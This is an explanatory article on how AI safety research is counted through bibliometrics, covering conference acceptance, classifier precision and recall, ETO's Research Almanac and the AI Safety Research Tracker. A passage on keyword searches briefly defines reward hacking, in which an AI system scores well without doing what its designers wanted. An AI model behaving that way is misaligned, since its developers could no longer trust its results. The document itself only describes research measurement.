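# Counting AI safety papers at machine-learning conferences, and what the counts show about researchers entering the field

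## The conferences, their papers and the terms used in counting them

AI safety research is work on keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Universities, AI companies and non-profit organisations all do this work, but nobody keeps a register of it. People who want to know how much there is, and whether it is growing, have therefore relied mostly on bibliometrics, the measurement of research through its publications, citations, authors and acknowledgments. They usually count papers at three annual conferences in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind most present-day AI. Estimates of the share of papers about safety range from well under 1% to over 8%, depending on the year, the conferences and how the counter defines "safety".

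### How a paper gets into a conference

Most sciences publish their results in journals, but machine learning, like much of computer science, uses conferences. Researchers submit complete papers, other researchers review them, and the organisers publish the accepted ones as the conference's proceedings. The authors also present their work at the meeting. One attraction is the meeting itself, which Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025) describes as a place to present findings and meet peers and collaborators. Another is probably speed, because a conference has to decide on every paper before a fixed date, whereas a journal reviews on a rolling schedule. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set 6 May as the deadline for full papers and 24 September as the date for decisions, twenty weeks later. Prestige also keeps researchers publishing at conferences.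 *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) counted citations to the papers of seven leading conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found an average of 127 for NeurIPS papers and 230 for ICLR papers, so authors have little reason to wait for a journal.

Most counts of safety papers use three conferences: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Their subjects overlap almost completely. ICLR meets in spring, ICML in summer and NeurIPS in December, so authors can revise a paper that one conference rejects and submit it to the next.

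The NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026) sets out the procedure in detail, and the other two conferences follow much the same outline. Authors submit an anonymous paper of at most nine pages, not counting references and appendices. Reviewers, many of whom have their own papers in the same round, bid for the ones they would like to read. Review is double-blind, so reviewers do not know who wrote a paper and authors do not know who reviewed it. The authors see the reviews and respond to each. The reviewers then discuss the paper with an area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of submissions, and the area chair makes the decision together with a senior area chair. If a paper is accepted, its authors prepare a final version, in which they may adjust the title and abstract but may not add or remove authors. They must also state who funded the work, since the anonymous version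 carried no acknowledgments. Any attempt to trace funders through papers relies on these statements.

The three conferences reject most submissions. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of the 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025, or 24.5%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that acceptance rates at all three conferences stayed between 20 and 30% from 2019 to 2026. The post introduced the AI Safety Research Tracker, a dataset that labels every paper accepted at the three conferences since 2019. A count of accepted papers depends on reviewers' decisions as well as on what researchers submit. If reviewers became more receptive to safety as a subject, the count would rise even with the same people doing the same work.

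### Workshops, preprints and journals

The main track is a conference's principal programme of peer-reviewed papers, and a "NeurIPS paper" is a main-track paper unless the person counting says otherwise. NeurIPS also has separate tracks for evaluations and datasets and for position papers, which argue for a view. It also hosts workshops, which are short meetings on a single subject whose organisers choose the papers, usually after lighter review. For 2026, NeurIPS accepted 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals. Many workshops are non-archival, meaning that a paper presented there does not count as published and its authors can still submit the same work to the main track.

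A preprint is a paper that its authors post online without review, often months before any conference decides whether to accept it. NeurIPS permits preprints but tells reviewers not to look for them. Researchers also publish in journals, including the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. When NeurIPS announced its 2026 Journal Track, it gave 88 recent journal papers a place at the December meeting.

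The same research can thus appear as a preprint in spring, a workshop paper in summer and a main-track paper in December, and adding the three lists together counts it three times. Counting only main-track papers avoids this but misses work that never reaches the main track. The makers of the AI Safety Research Tracker concede that a large part of safety work appears in workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts.

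### Growing conferences and the safety share

For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues collected the main-track papers of five leading conferences: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, and two that cover AI more generally, AAAI and IJCAI. The yearly total rose from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024.

| Conference | 2014 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
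| NeurIPS | 411 | 1,428 | 4,035 |
| ICML | 310 | 773 | 2,610 |
| ICLR | 38 | 502 | 2,260 |
| AAAI | 447 | 1,146 | 2,331 |
| IJCAI | no meeting | 846 | 790 |
| All five | 1,206 | 4,695 | 12,026 |

The tenfold rise slightly overstates the growth because IJCAI did not meet in 2014. The other four conferences together grew 9.3-fold. Growth also varied widely between conferences. Ma and colleagues put the yearly average at about 26% for NeurIPS, 55% for ICLR and 5% for IJCAI. Their set of seven conferences leaves out ICML and adds three on language processing.

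With growth like this, nearly every subject can show a rising count. A topic that made up a steady 1% of the five conferences would have gone from 12 papers to 120 without gaining any ground on the rest of the field. The usual remedy is to divide:

safety share = safety papers ÷ all papers in the same set and period

Suppose a conference accepts 2,000 papers in one year, 40 of them on safety, and 5,000 papers some years later, 75 of them on safety. The count of safety papers has nearly doubled, but their share has fallen from 2.0% to 1.5%. The growth of a count is the growth of the share multiplied by the growth of the conferences. Silva and Oduro (2026) report shares for this reason in *Whose Safety?*. Across the ten conferences they studied, the number of safety papers rose about 38-fold between 2020 and 2025. The conferences grew 2.9-fold, so the share rose 13-fold.

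Accepted papers, the denominator of the safety share, are easier to count than safety papers, the numerator. The AI Safety Research Tracker and Coakley and colleagues report identical combined totals for NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in each of 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (8,905 papers in 2024), but their totals for 2021 differ by 298 papers. When two counts of the same conferences give very different safety shares, the difference almost certainly comes from how many papers each counts as safety papers.

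### Deciding which papers are about safety

People who count AI safety papers use two main definitions of safety research. The frontier definition covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Aligning a system means getting it to pursue what people intend, and interpreting it means working out what goes on inside it. The broad definition also covers robustness, explainability, bias and reliability in any AI system. Silva and Oduro use the frontier definition, while the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes a dashboard of research output called the Research Almanac, uses the broad one.

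ETO's definition of safety research includes robustness to adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to fool a system. It therefore covers a paper on how to stop a car's road-sign recogniser from misreading a stop sign covered in stickers. Silva and Oduro would not count that paper, because they file the robustness of narrow vision models under reliability. Both would count a similar paper about attacks on a chatbot. ETO's set is broader, but it does not include everything in Silva and Oduro's. ETO ordinarily leaves out research agendas and treats policy papers as unlikely to qualify, while Silva and Oduro give technical governance and policy its own heading within safety.

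People who count safety papers use a classifier to apply their definition to tens of thousands of papers. A classifier is a program, now often a large language model, that labels each paper as safety or not, commonly from the title and abstract alone. Three rates describe how accurate its labels are. Precision is the fraction of papers labelled safety that are safety papers under the chosen definition. Recall is the fraction of safety papers that the classifier finds. The false-positive rate is the fraction of non-safety papers that it labels as safety.

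Here is an invented set of 1,000 papers, 40 of which really are about safety:

| | Labelled safety | Labelled not safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really safety | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Really not safety | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Precision is 32 out of 80, or 40%. Recall is 32 out of 40, or 80%. The false-positive rate is 48 out of 960, or 5%. The classifier has labelled 944 of the 1,000 papers correctly, which sounds respectable, and yet it puts the safety share at 8% when the truth is 4%. Papers on other subjects outnumber safety papers 24 to one, so a 5% slice of the large pile outweighs 80% of the small one. In general:

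measured share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

The formula shows that even a constant error rate can distort apparent growth. If the true share in the example doubled to 8%, the share measured by the same classifier would rise by only a little over a third, to 11%.

A very low measured share limits how high the false-positive rate can be. The AI Safety Research Tracker labels only 9 of 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety, so even if all nine labels were wrong, its false-positive rate that year would be about 0.3%. The rate may have risen since, because as language models became a common subject, more papers will have been close to the boundary of what counts as safety, where a classifier is most likely to be wrong.

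Real classifiers can combine high accuracy with mediocre precision. Coakley and colleagues used a language model to record which papers documented their code, data and methods, and checked its answers by hand on 160 papers. When judging whether a paper specified the software it depended on, the model was right 96% of the time, but its precision was only 72%. Those figures correspond to the model marking 18 papers "yes", 13 of them correctly.

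Counters can reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. Silva and Oduro favoured recall in their first screening by telling the model to keep any paper it was unsure about. A second, more careful pass then removed 31% of the 3,172 safety candidates. ETO built its classifier from simple rules, many of them based on keywords, and kept only rules with a precision of at least 74% on a test set. That minimum applied to each rule separately, so the precision of the finished classifier may differ.

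### What people want the counts to prove

People count safety papers for different reasons. Silva and Oduro wanted to know whether the field addresses harm to Black communities at all. Much of the other interest comes from how safety research is funded. Funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, have funded academic safety research, partly in the hope of drawing mainstream machine-learning researchers into the subject. The main one is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, which the AI Safety Research Tracker found credited in 120 safety papers. It is hard to observe directly whether the researchers came, because changes of mind, hiring decisions and abandoned projects mostly stay private. Papers are the most accessible evidence because they are public and dated, and they name their authors and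 often their funders.

Readers use the counts to support three claims, often without separating them. One is that more safety papers exist than before. A count can support this claim directly if the definition of a safety paper and the error rates stay roughly the same from year to year. Even then, some of the growth may be relabelling, in which researchers use safety terms to describe work they would have done anyway.

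Another claim is that more people write safety papers. Testing it requires the authors' names, because the number of papers can rise without new researchers. If the same hundred researchers write 50 papers one year and 100 the next, output doubles though no one has joined the field. Funders who hoped to bring in established researchers need evidence of migration, a lasting move into safety work by a researcher with an earlier record in another subject. This requires publication histories as well as names, because more new doctoral students would also increase the number of authors.

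The claim that funding caused the growth is the hardest to support, because it depends on what would have happened without the money. An acknowledgment in a safety paper is good evidence that its author received a grant. But the author might have written the same paper on a different grant, or might have won this one because they were already working on safety.

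## Estimates drawn from the whole research literature

Counts of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR papers miss the safety research that appears elsewhere. To include it, several groups have tried to pick out the safety papers in databases that index research of every kind. These databases hold millions of records, too many to read, so the totals depend mostly on how each group selects papers. The groups have used keyword searches, lists compiled by hand, chains of references and trained classifiers, and their totals range from a few hundred papers to more than 50,000.

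### Keyword searches and hand-compiled lists

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched the academic databases Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work from 1985 to 2019. They divided safety into eleven areas and wrote one or more queries for each. To count under adversarial robustness, a paper only had to contain the phrase "adversarial examples". To count under reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, it had to contain "AI" and one of four phrases such as "wireheading" or "reward tampering". The team adjusted the queries until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant, but they had no comparable estimate of recall, the share of relevant papers that the queries found. They gave up on some areas, including verifiability, because every query for them returned too many irrelevant results, so a count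 like this leaves out topics that lack a distinctive vocabulary.

Juric and colleagues found that AI safety research had increased markedly since 2015, mostly because of work on interpretability and explainability. They found very little policy research before 2018. They charted each topic separately and gave no overall total, but 3,052 of the documents had "machine learning" as a keyword, so the set probably contained several thousand. Many of these had little connection to present-day concerns about advanced AI. "Fuzzy systems" was a keyword 929 times and "genetic algorithms" 738 times, and the journal with the most papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*. One reason may be that nearly all the queries searched every field of a record, so a paper could be included because of a passing mention. Juric and colleagues also acknowledged that the number of publishing outlets had grown, but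 they did not correct for this by calculating the share of all papers that were about safety.

*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) selected papers by motive instead of vocabulary. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, and Riedel and Deibel built the list largely to help donors compare organisations working on its safety. A paper qualified if the challenge of making such AI safe had directly motivated it and it had something substantive to add, even if it didn't mention transformative AI. They left out papers that would probably have been written without that concern. Their rule is close to a direct test for relabelling, and it produced a short list. The list has about 360 papers from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations with a declared interest in safety, which was the part they tried to make complete, and about 570 other items,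 including blog posts and older work.

Motive is hard to infer from a paper, though. A machine-learning researcher commenting on the database pointed out that it included one paper by Dan Hendrycks on robustness but not another from the same year with four times the citations. The main difference was that the first had co-authors at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Riedel and Deibel agreed that the list favoured safety organisations, because they found papers mostly by asking those organisations and by reading review articles. They also thought Hendrycks's papers were borderline, since he might well have written them even if nobody worried about transformative AI. The commenter replied that most of the included papers from DeepMind and from a safety centre at Berkeley would fail that test too. I think the commenter's point matters for any attempt to use such a list to detect researchers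 moving into safety, because an established professor who took up safety at an ordinary university department would be among the last to appear on it.

The yearly figures are difficult to interpret. The 17 organisations produced 73 technical safety papers in 2019 and only 50 in 2020. With papers from everyone else included, the total fell less, from 92 to 82, and blog posts rose from 125 to 161. Riedel and Deibel considered the pandemic, a shift towards blogging and delays in hearing about new papers, but found none of these convincing as a full explanation. They warned readers not to draw strong conclusions.

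Two years later, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) found a similar dip. For *Researching Alignment Research*, they collected writing on alignment from several sources, including the preprint server arXiv and the Alignment Forum, a website devoted to the subject. They selected forum posts by where they appeared. The field was growing quickly, but the number of arXiv preprints seemed to have fallen in recent years. In a post about the project, *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI*, they reported that the decline was spurious and that they had corrected the published dataset. The growth also needs careful interpretation, because posts multiply when a forum becomes popular and a few people can write many of them. The post's chart names six researchers with more than 60 articles each.

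### Chains of references

Safety papers tend to cite other safety papers, so another way to find them is to start with a list of known ones, called seeds, and collect the papers that cite them. The maker of a database released in 2026 asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to find as many safety papers as it could, drawing on existing lists. This produced about 350 seeds. Some 8,000 papers cited at least three of them, and Claude classified about 3,000 of those as clearly about safety. That is fewer than half, which suggests that citing safety research is only weak evidence that a paper is about safety. Later additions brought the database to nearly 4,000 papers.

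The choice of seeds affects which subjects the final set includes. Suppose that two papers, equally about safety, each cite eight earlier works from their own branch of safety research. The seed list includes 60% of the works cited in the first paper's branch and 10% of those cited in the second's. If each citation has an independent chance of landing on a seed, the first paper has a 95% chance of citing at least three seeds and the second has a 4% chance. The final set therefore leaves out nearly all papers from a branch that the seed list covers thinly, however many papers that branch has.

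Seeds also distort the trend, because a paper can cite only work that already exists. If 40 of the 350 seeds were available in 2020, a paper written that year had to cite three of those 40 to qualify, while a paper written in 2026 could cite any three of the 350. The number of qualifying papers would rise over time even if researchers wrote the same number of safety papers every year. The database's maker suspected that papers from 2020 and 2021 in particular were missing, and noted that work outside the citation network, such as blog posts, was underrepresented. Following citations can also miss newcomers, because researchers who have just moved into safety from another subject may still cite mostly their old literature.

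One way to avoid seeds is to sort papers by their text. *S2ORC Safety*, by matthewkenney, describes a set of 16,806 papers on AI safety and adjacent subjects, taken from a large collection of computer-science papers. The procedure groups papers with similar wording, then uses a language model to screen whole groups and then label individual papers. The first screening could lose a safety paper in an otherwise irrelevant group, so the procedure includes a second look at suspicious exclusions. The set is more than four times the size of the reference-chain database, but it has looser criteria for inclusion, so the two totals do not measure the same thing.

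For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Scopus and Web of Science for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design, training, operation or removal. The search found 2,666 papers, and following references from 11 influential papers, some of them preprints, added 117. They then read the results and excluded papers that did not focus on AI, did not state a clear need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow use. After two rounds of screening, 383 papers remained, or 14% of the total.

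The number of papers in this set grew at an increasing rate from 2016, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh attribute partly to the spread of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind most current AI. They ran the search on 1 November 2023, so the final year is incomplete. Their main purpose was to show that safety research covers far more than existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The largest group of papers concerned noisy data and outliers. This supports their case, but less than it appears to, because "robust" was one of only three word stems in the safety part of the query, so the search was likely to return many robustness papers.

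### What the Research Almanac counts

ETO's Research Almanac covers far more literature than any of these projects and is the source of the widely repeated estimate that safety makes up 2% of AI research. ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with few harmful side effects, under real-world conditions. Its reasoning is that a system can perform well in the laboratory and still fail in use because the data or task is different or somebody attacks it.

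Its guidance for annotators draws the boundary in some detail:

| Subject | Ordinarily counts | Ordinarily does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Coping with noisy, unfamiliar or hostile inputs | Making AI more accurate or efficient in general |
| Ethics | Making a system follow a specific idea of fairness | Arguing about what fairness is |
| Data | Removing unwanted bias from training data | Producing data responsibly, unless this affects the deployed system |
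| Consequences | Harm that follows directly from a system's actions | Indirect effects, such as destabilising a type of government |
| Oversight | Monitoring and controlling AI systems | Using AI to prevent crime or detect intrusions |

ETO's definition of safety research also includes explainability, alignment with human values and the problem of specifying a system's goals. It excludes bibliometric studies of safety research and most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. ETO tells annotators to leave out any article whose subject is unclear. Though strict about relevance, the definition covers many subjects that the frontier definition excludes. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning among the prominent clusters of safety research.

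### From annotations to a classifier

ETO's *Documentation* of its Merged Academic Corpus describes how ETO counts the articles that fit the definition. The corpus combines five sources, including OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and holds more than 280 million articles after duplicates are removed. A first set of models identifies the articles about AI. ETO trained these models on preprints, whose authors assign them to subjects such as computer vision or robotics. A separate classifier then identifies safety research among those articles.

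To build the safety classifier, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant to safety or not. Other researchers at its parent organisation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), independently marked 256 of the same articles. The two groups agreed on 75% of these, though some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. They disagreed on about 64 articles, so any count that uses this definition is uncertain.

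ETO had fewer than 3,000 training examples, which is not many, so it used weak supervision, which replaces some hand labels with rough automatic ones. Staff wrote 83 labelling functions, each a simple rule that votes on whether an article is about safety or abstains. Sixty-nine used keywords, text patterns or ranges of publication dates, and 14 used an article's membership in a cluster of similarly worded articles. An average of about five functions voted on each article. ETO combined their votes into provisional labels for a larger set, including 15,000 unannotated AI articles, and trained the final classifier on those labels. The 74% precision requirement applied to each function at this intermediate stage.

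The finished classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% on annotated articles that ETO had set aside for testing. If those rates held across the whole literature, the articles wrongly labelled as safety would roughly offset the safety articles the classifier missed. For every 1,000 articles labelled as safety, 731 would be labelled correctly, and the true number of safety articles would be about 916.

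There is good reason to doubt that ETO's published test scores hold for the research literature as a whole. The scores, which include one that averages performance on safety and non-safety articles, imply that roughly three in ten test articles were about safety, whereas the proportion in the whole literature is closer to one in fifty. They also imply that the classifier wrongly labelled about 13% of the non-safety test articles as safety. Its error rate must be lower across the whole literature, because otherwise safety would appear to make up at least 13% of AI research. The test error rate is probably higher because ETO gathered many of its test articles from safety-related conferences and workshops, where even the irrelevant articles are hard to tell apart from safety research.

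The test does not measure the false-positive rate across all AI articles, which is the rate that matters here. Small differences in that rate have large effects. If the measured share of safety articles is 2% and recall is 80%, a false-positive rate of 0.5% would mean a true share of 1.9%, with about three-quarters of the safety labels correct. A rate of 1% would mean a true share of 1.3%, with about half the labels correct. Checking a random sample of the articles labelled safety would directly estimate the share of those labels that are correct.

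### The counts since 2017

ETO has published three editions of its safety figures, each covering six calendar years. The first counted about 30,000 articles for 2017–2022. The second, reported in *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 for 2018–2023. The third, the current Almanac page, covers 2019–2024 and lists 11,829 articles with an author at an American organisation and 6,772 with an author at a Chinese one. ETO gives these as 21% and 12% of the total, and both percentages imply a total of about 56,000.

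| Years | Safety articles | Growth, first year to last | Share of AI research | With US authors | With Chinese authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 315% | 2% | 40% | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 312% | about 2% | 30% | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (implied) | – | about 2.8% (implied) | 21% | 12% |

The implied share in the last row comes from figures on AI in medicine. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that nearly 200,000 articles on that subject make up roughly 10% of English-language AI research from 2019 to 2024. The total would then be about 2 million articles, and 56,000 is 2.8% of that. Both inputs are rounded, so the estimate can't be more precise than "a little under 3%".

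The table does not show a reliable trend from top to bottom, because the data changed between editions. The second edition's figures correspond to about 13,500 articles with American authors. The third has 11,829, although it drops only 2018 and adds 2024. ETO also reports that American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so replacing 2018 with 2024 ought to have raised the number. The most likely explanation is that ETO's records were revised in October 2025, when it updated both its underlying sources and its method of identifying authors' organisations. The fall in the American share from 40% to 21% is therefore partly, and perhaps mostly, a result of changes in the data.

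The total may have changed for similar reasons. It was 15,000 articles higher in the second edition than in the first. If the figures for the overlapping years had stayed the same, researchers would have had to publish more than 15,000 safety articles in 2023 alone, at least a third of the six-year total. ETO did see an especially large jump that year. But databases also take time to register new publications, and ETO warns that the latest two years may be materially incomplete. Some of the extra 15,000 may have been articles from 2021 and 2022 that were not yet in the corpus when ETO made its first count.

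Growth rates within the current edition avoid the problem of comparing editions, though late registration can still affect them. From 2019 to 2024, the number of articles grew by 365% for China and 1,481% for India, compared with 119% for the United Kingdom and 66% for the United States. According to ETO's *Documentation* of the Almanac, an article with authors in two countries counts once for each, so the national figures overlap. They also leave out articles with neither an English title nor an English abstract, which affects China most.

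The work is also spread across many organisations. Carnegie Mellon University has the most safety articles of any organisation on ETO's page, but its 646 are only a little over 1% of the implied total. Riedel and Deibel could cover much of what they meant by safety research by writing to 17 organisations. No such short list exists under the broad definition, and most of the authors probably have little connection with the community Riedel and Deibel had in mind.

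### How a flat 2% can hide a rising share

The first two editions both put safety at about 2% of AI research, but each pools six years, so the figures can't show whether safety only kept pace with the field. According to ETO, the number of safety articles published per year rose by 312% between 2018 and 2023, to 4.1 times its starting level. Safety's share was therefore higher in 2023 than in 2018 unless AI research as a whole grew at least 4.1-fold.

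As an illustration, if AI research doubled over those years, and AI research and safety research each grew at a steady rate, the yearly safety share would have to rise from about 1.3% in 2018 to 2.6% in 2023 to produce 45,000 safety articles and a pooled share of 2%. The pooled figure alone doesn't show that doubling. If AI research tripled instead, the share would rise by a little over a third. The pooled figure also gives most weight to the later, larger years, so it is closer to the recent share than a simple average of the six yearly shares would be.

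The share is also rounded, so "about 2%" could mean anything from 1.5% to 2.5%. For 45,000 safety articles, that implies a total of between 1.8 million and 3 million AI articles. The implied 2.8% for 2019–2024 may reflect a real increase, which the 312% growth in safety articles makes plausible, or it may reflect the revisions to the corpus. The published totals are not enough to distinguish the two.

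Yearly shares would settle much of this, and anyone with some programming skill can calculate them. ETO's *Documentation* for its Emerging Technology Overlay describes a public file of the AI and AI-safety labels that the same classifiers assigned to individual works in OpenAlex. Dividing the number of works labelled safety by the number labelled AI gives the safety share for each year. OpenAlex is only one of the Almanac's five sources, so the results would differ somewhat from the Almanac's.

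### Publication year as a clue to safety

A yearly series would still depend on a classifier that may exaggerate growth. ETO lists publication year among the heuristics it used to separate safety research from other work. This is sensible because an AI paper from 1995 is very unlikely to be about safety. But if a classifier uses an early date as evidence that a paper is not about safety, it will find fewer safety papers in early years partly because of their dates, and the measured growth will be too steep.

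The test scores suggest that such a rule labelled early articles as not safety, rather than late ones as safety. Only about three in ten annotated articles were about safety, so labelling everything after a certain year as safety would have been unlikely to reach 74% precision, whereas labelling everything before a certain year as not safety would have started at around 70% and needed only a small improvement. Labelling early articles this way would lower the early counts.

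How much this matters depends on the cut-off year and on whether the final classifier received the publication year as an input, neither of which ETO specifies. A rule against articles from before 2010 would have little effect on measured growth since 2017, whereas a 2019 cut-off could have a large one. ETO describes the classifier as a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that weights features of each article, but does not list the features. If publication year was one of them, two articles with identical abstracts could receive different labels because of their dates. Even if it was not, year could have influenced the provisional labels used in training, and the model might then have learned to favour words that happen to be common in recent papers.

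The count for 2024 could also be too low. ETO launched the Almanac in May 2023, and ETO's log of major changes lists no revision of the safety classifier since. Keyword rules from that time may miss papers that use terms safety researchers adopted later, which would have reduced the classifier's recall.

The growth is unlikely to be entirely an artefact. Juric and colleagues found an increase from 2015 or 2016, as did Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, and neither group used a paper's date as evidence of its relevance. Their results support the direction of ETO's trend but not its size. A better check would be to have people label random samples of AI articles from 2018 and 2023 without seeing the dates. If ETO's precision and recall were about the same in both years, the fourfold growth would be much more credible. The samples would need to be large, since only a few percent of the articles would be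 about safety.

### How the 2% figure spread

ETO gave its first analysis exclusively to the news site Semafor in 2024. Semafor led with the finding that safety accounts for "only 2% of overall AI research" and contrasted this with the prominence of safety in debates about regulation. It also reported national shares for 2017–2021, when safety made up 5% of 172,621 AI papers by American authors and 1% of China's. Because the national shares differ so much, the 5% figure is a better starting point than the worldwide average for arguments about American research priorities.

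The article did say that Semafor's figure rested on a broad definition and that much company research is never published. It also disclosed that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, which funds safety research and might welcome evidence that the subject is neglected. That funding is a reason to examine the method but is not in itself evidence of bias, and ETO's broad definition raised the share rather than lowering it. According to ETO, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation partly funded the topic classifications.

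Semafor's reporter then used the number in a policy argument, suggesting that elected officials would achieve more by funding basic AI research, including computing power for academics, than by passing a comprehensive AI law. He also noted that 30,000 safety papers is a large number for such a young technology. Writers can thus use the same count to argue that safety research is neglected or abundant, depending on whether they quote the share or the total.

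The following year ETO repeated the 2% figure for 2018–2023 and again called safety research a drop in the bucket, while noting that its classifier sometimes produces false positives. Its 2026 announcement of the current edition, *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, gives a share for medicine but none for safety. Anyone who quotes 2% today is therefore using a pooled estimate that stops in 2023, when research responding to ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had only begun to be published.

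## Counts of every paper accepted at the main conferences

ETO's six-year totals don't show how the safety share changed from year to year. Conference papers are easier to track by year because each conference publishes a complete list of accepted papers, and the lists are short enough for a language model to go through every abstract. Two projects did this in 2026, both using a frontier definition of safety. The AI Safety Research Tracker covers three conferences from 2019 to 2026, and Silva and Oduro counted papers at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. In both counts, safety papers made up less than 1% of accepted papers in 2020 and a little over 6% in 2025.

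### How the Tracker sorts papers

The Tracker covers the 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. Its makers gave the title and abstract of each paper to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and had it choose one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning frontier systems and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
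- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

Every paper gets only one class, even if it covers two subjects. For example, work on stopping chatbots from inventing facts would normally go under truthfulness, even if its authors consider it safety research. The makers call the boundaries between safety and neighbouring subjects inherently fuzzy.

The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains, such as interpretability, and rated, on a seven-point scale, how central safety was to the work. The team also searched the full text of these papers for mentions of organisations and funders.

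*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* describes revising the model's instructions until the results seemed fair by the post's own criteria, but it gives no precision or recall. The code, the labels and the model's written reasoning are public, so anyone can check the 2,328 papers labelled as safety for mistakes. Safety papers that the model missed are much harder to find, because they are scattered among the other 53,466.

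The makers also wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but they gave this up because language models judged it poorly and even people sometimes disagreed. The count therefore includes papers on narrow topics only loosely connected to the dangers that worry many safety researchers. It is much stricter than ETO's count, but a paper can qualify even if its authors never considered catastrophe.

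### The Tracker's yearly figures

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Between 2019 and 2026, the number of safety papers rose 111-fold while the total number of accepted papers rose 4.4-fold, so safety papers' share of the total rose 25-fold. About nine in ten of the safety papers date from 2024 or later.

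The share of safety papers rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%. The conferences also grew that year, but at the 2023 share they would have accepted only about 136 safety papers. They accepted 370, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The timing fits the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, since researchers needed months to start new projects and several more to get them through review.

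Papers about language models also became much more common in these years. Fewer than 100 of the 1,573 papers ICLR accepted in 2023 were directly about large language models, compared with 851 of the 5,355 accepted in 2026, according to *Кнут, пряник и галлюцинации* (2026), a report on the conference in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The share of ICLR papers about large language models therefore grew at least 2.5-fold, while the safety share at the three conferences grew 5.5-fold.

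Under the frontier definition, whether research on attacks counts as safety depends on the target. Silva and Oduro, who use almost the same classes as the Tracker, count attacks on chatbots as safety but not attacks on image classifiers. Someone who attacked image classifiers in 2019 and chatbots in 2025 would have moved from the reliability class to the safety class while doing much the same kind of work for the same reasons. Such moves probably account for some of the growth in the safety share. That growth is a real increase in research on the security of advanced systems, but we can infer little from it about whether researchers became more concerned about those systems.

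The 2026 figure covers only ICLR and ICML. The post still had the same figures in early September 2026, before NeurIPS was due to announce its decisions. In 2025, NeurIPS's 5,290 main-track papers made up 43% of the Tracker's total. The 2026 total is still nearly as high as the 2025 total because ICLR and ICML together accepted about 70% more papers than the year before.

The missing NeurIPS papers will probably not change the share much, because the Tracker's makers found similar shares at all three conferences. Suppose NeurIPS accepts 6,000 papers in 2026. If 6% of them are about safety, the share for the whole year falls to 7.6%, and if 10% are, it rises to 8.9%. Either way, the number of safety papers would grow by several hundred, so the 999 counted so far for 2026 should not be compared directly with the 744 for 2025.

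### How little the 2019 count can support

The 25-fold rise in share starts from a year with nine safety papers. The Tracker's model classified every accepted paper, so its count of nine has no sampling error. But the count is a noisy measure of how much safety research was going on, because the conferences reject at least 70% of submissions. If a handful of reviewers had decided differently, the count could easily have been six or thirteen.

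The Poisson distribution describes how much a count varies when each of many papers has a small, independent chance of adding to it. If the underlying average were 4.1 safety papers, a count of nine or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 17.1, a count of nine or fewer would be equally rare. The 95% interval for the underlying average is therefore about 4 to 17.

As a share of 2,701 papers, that interval runs from 0.15% to 0.63%. The 2026 share is 8.3%, so from chance variation alone the "25-fold" rise could be anywhere from about 13-fold to 55-fold. The 2026 count is large enough to add very little uncertainty.

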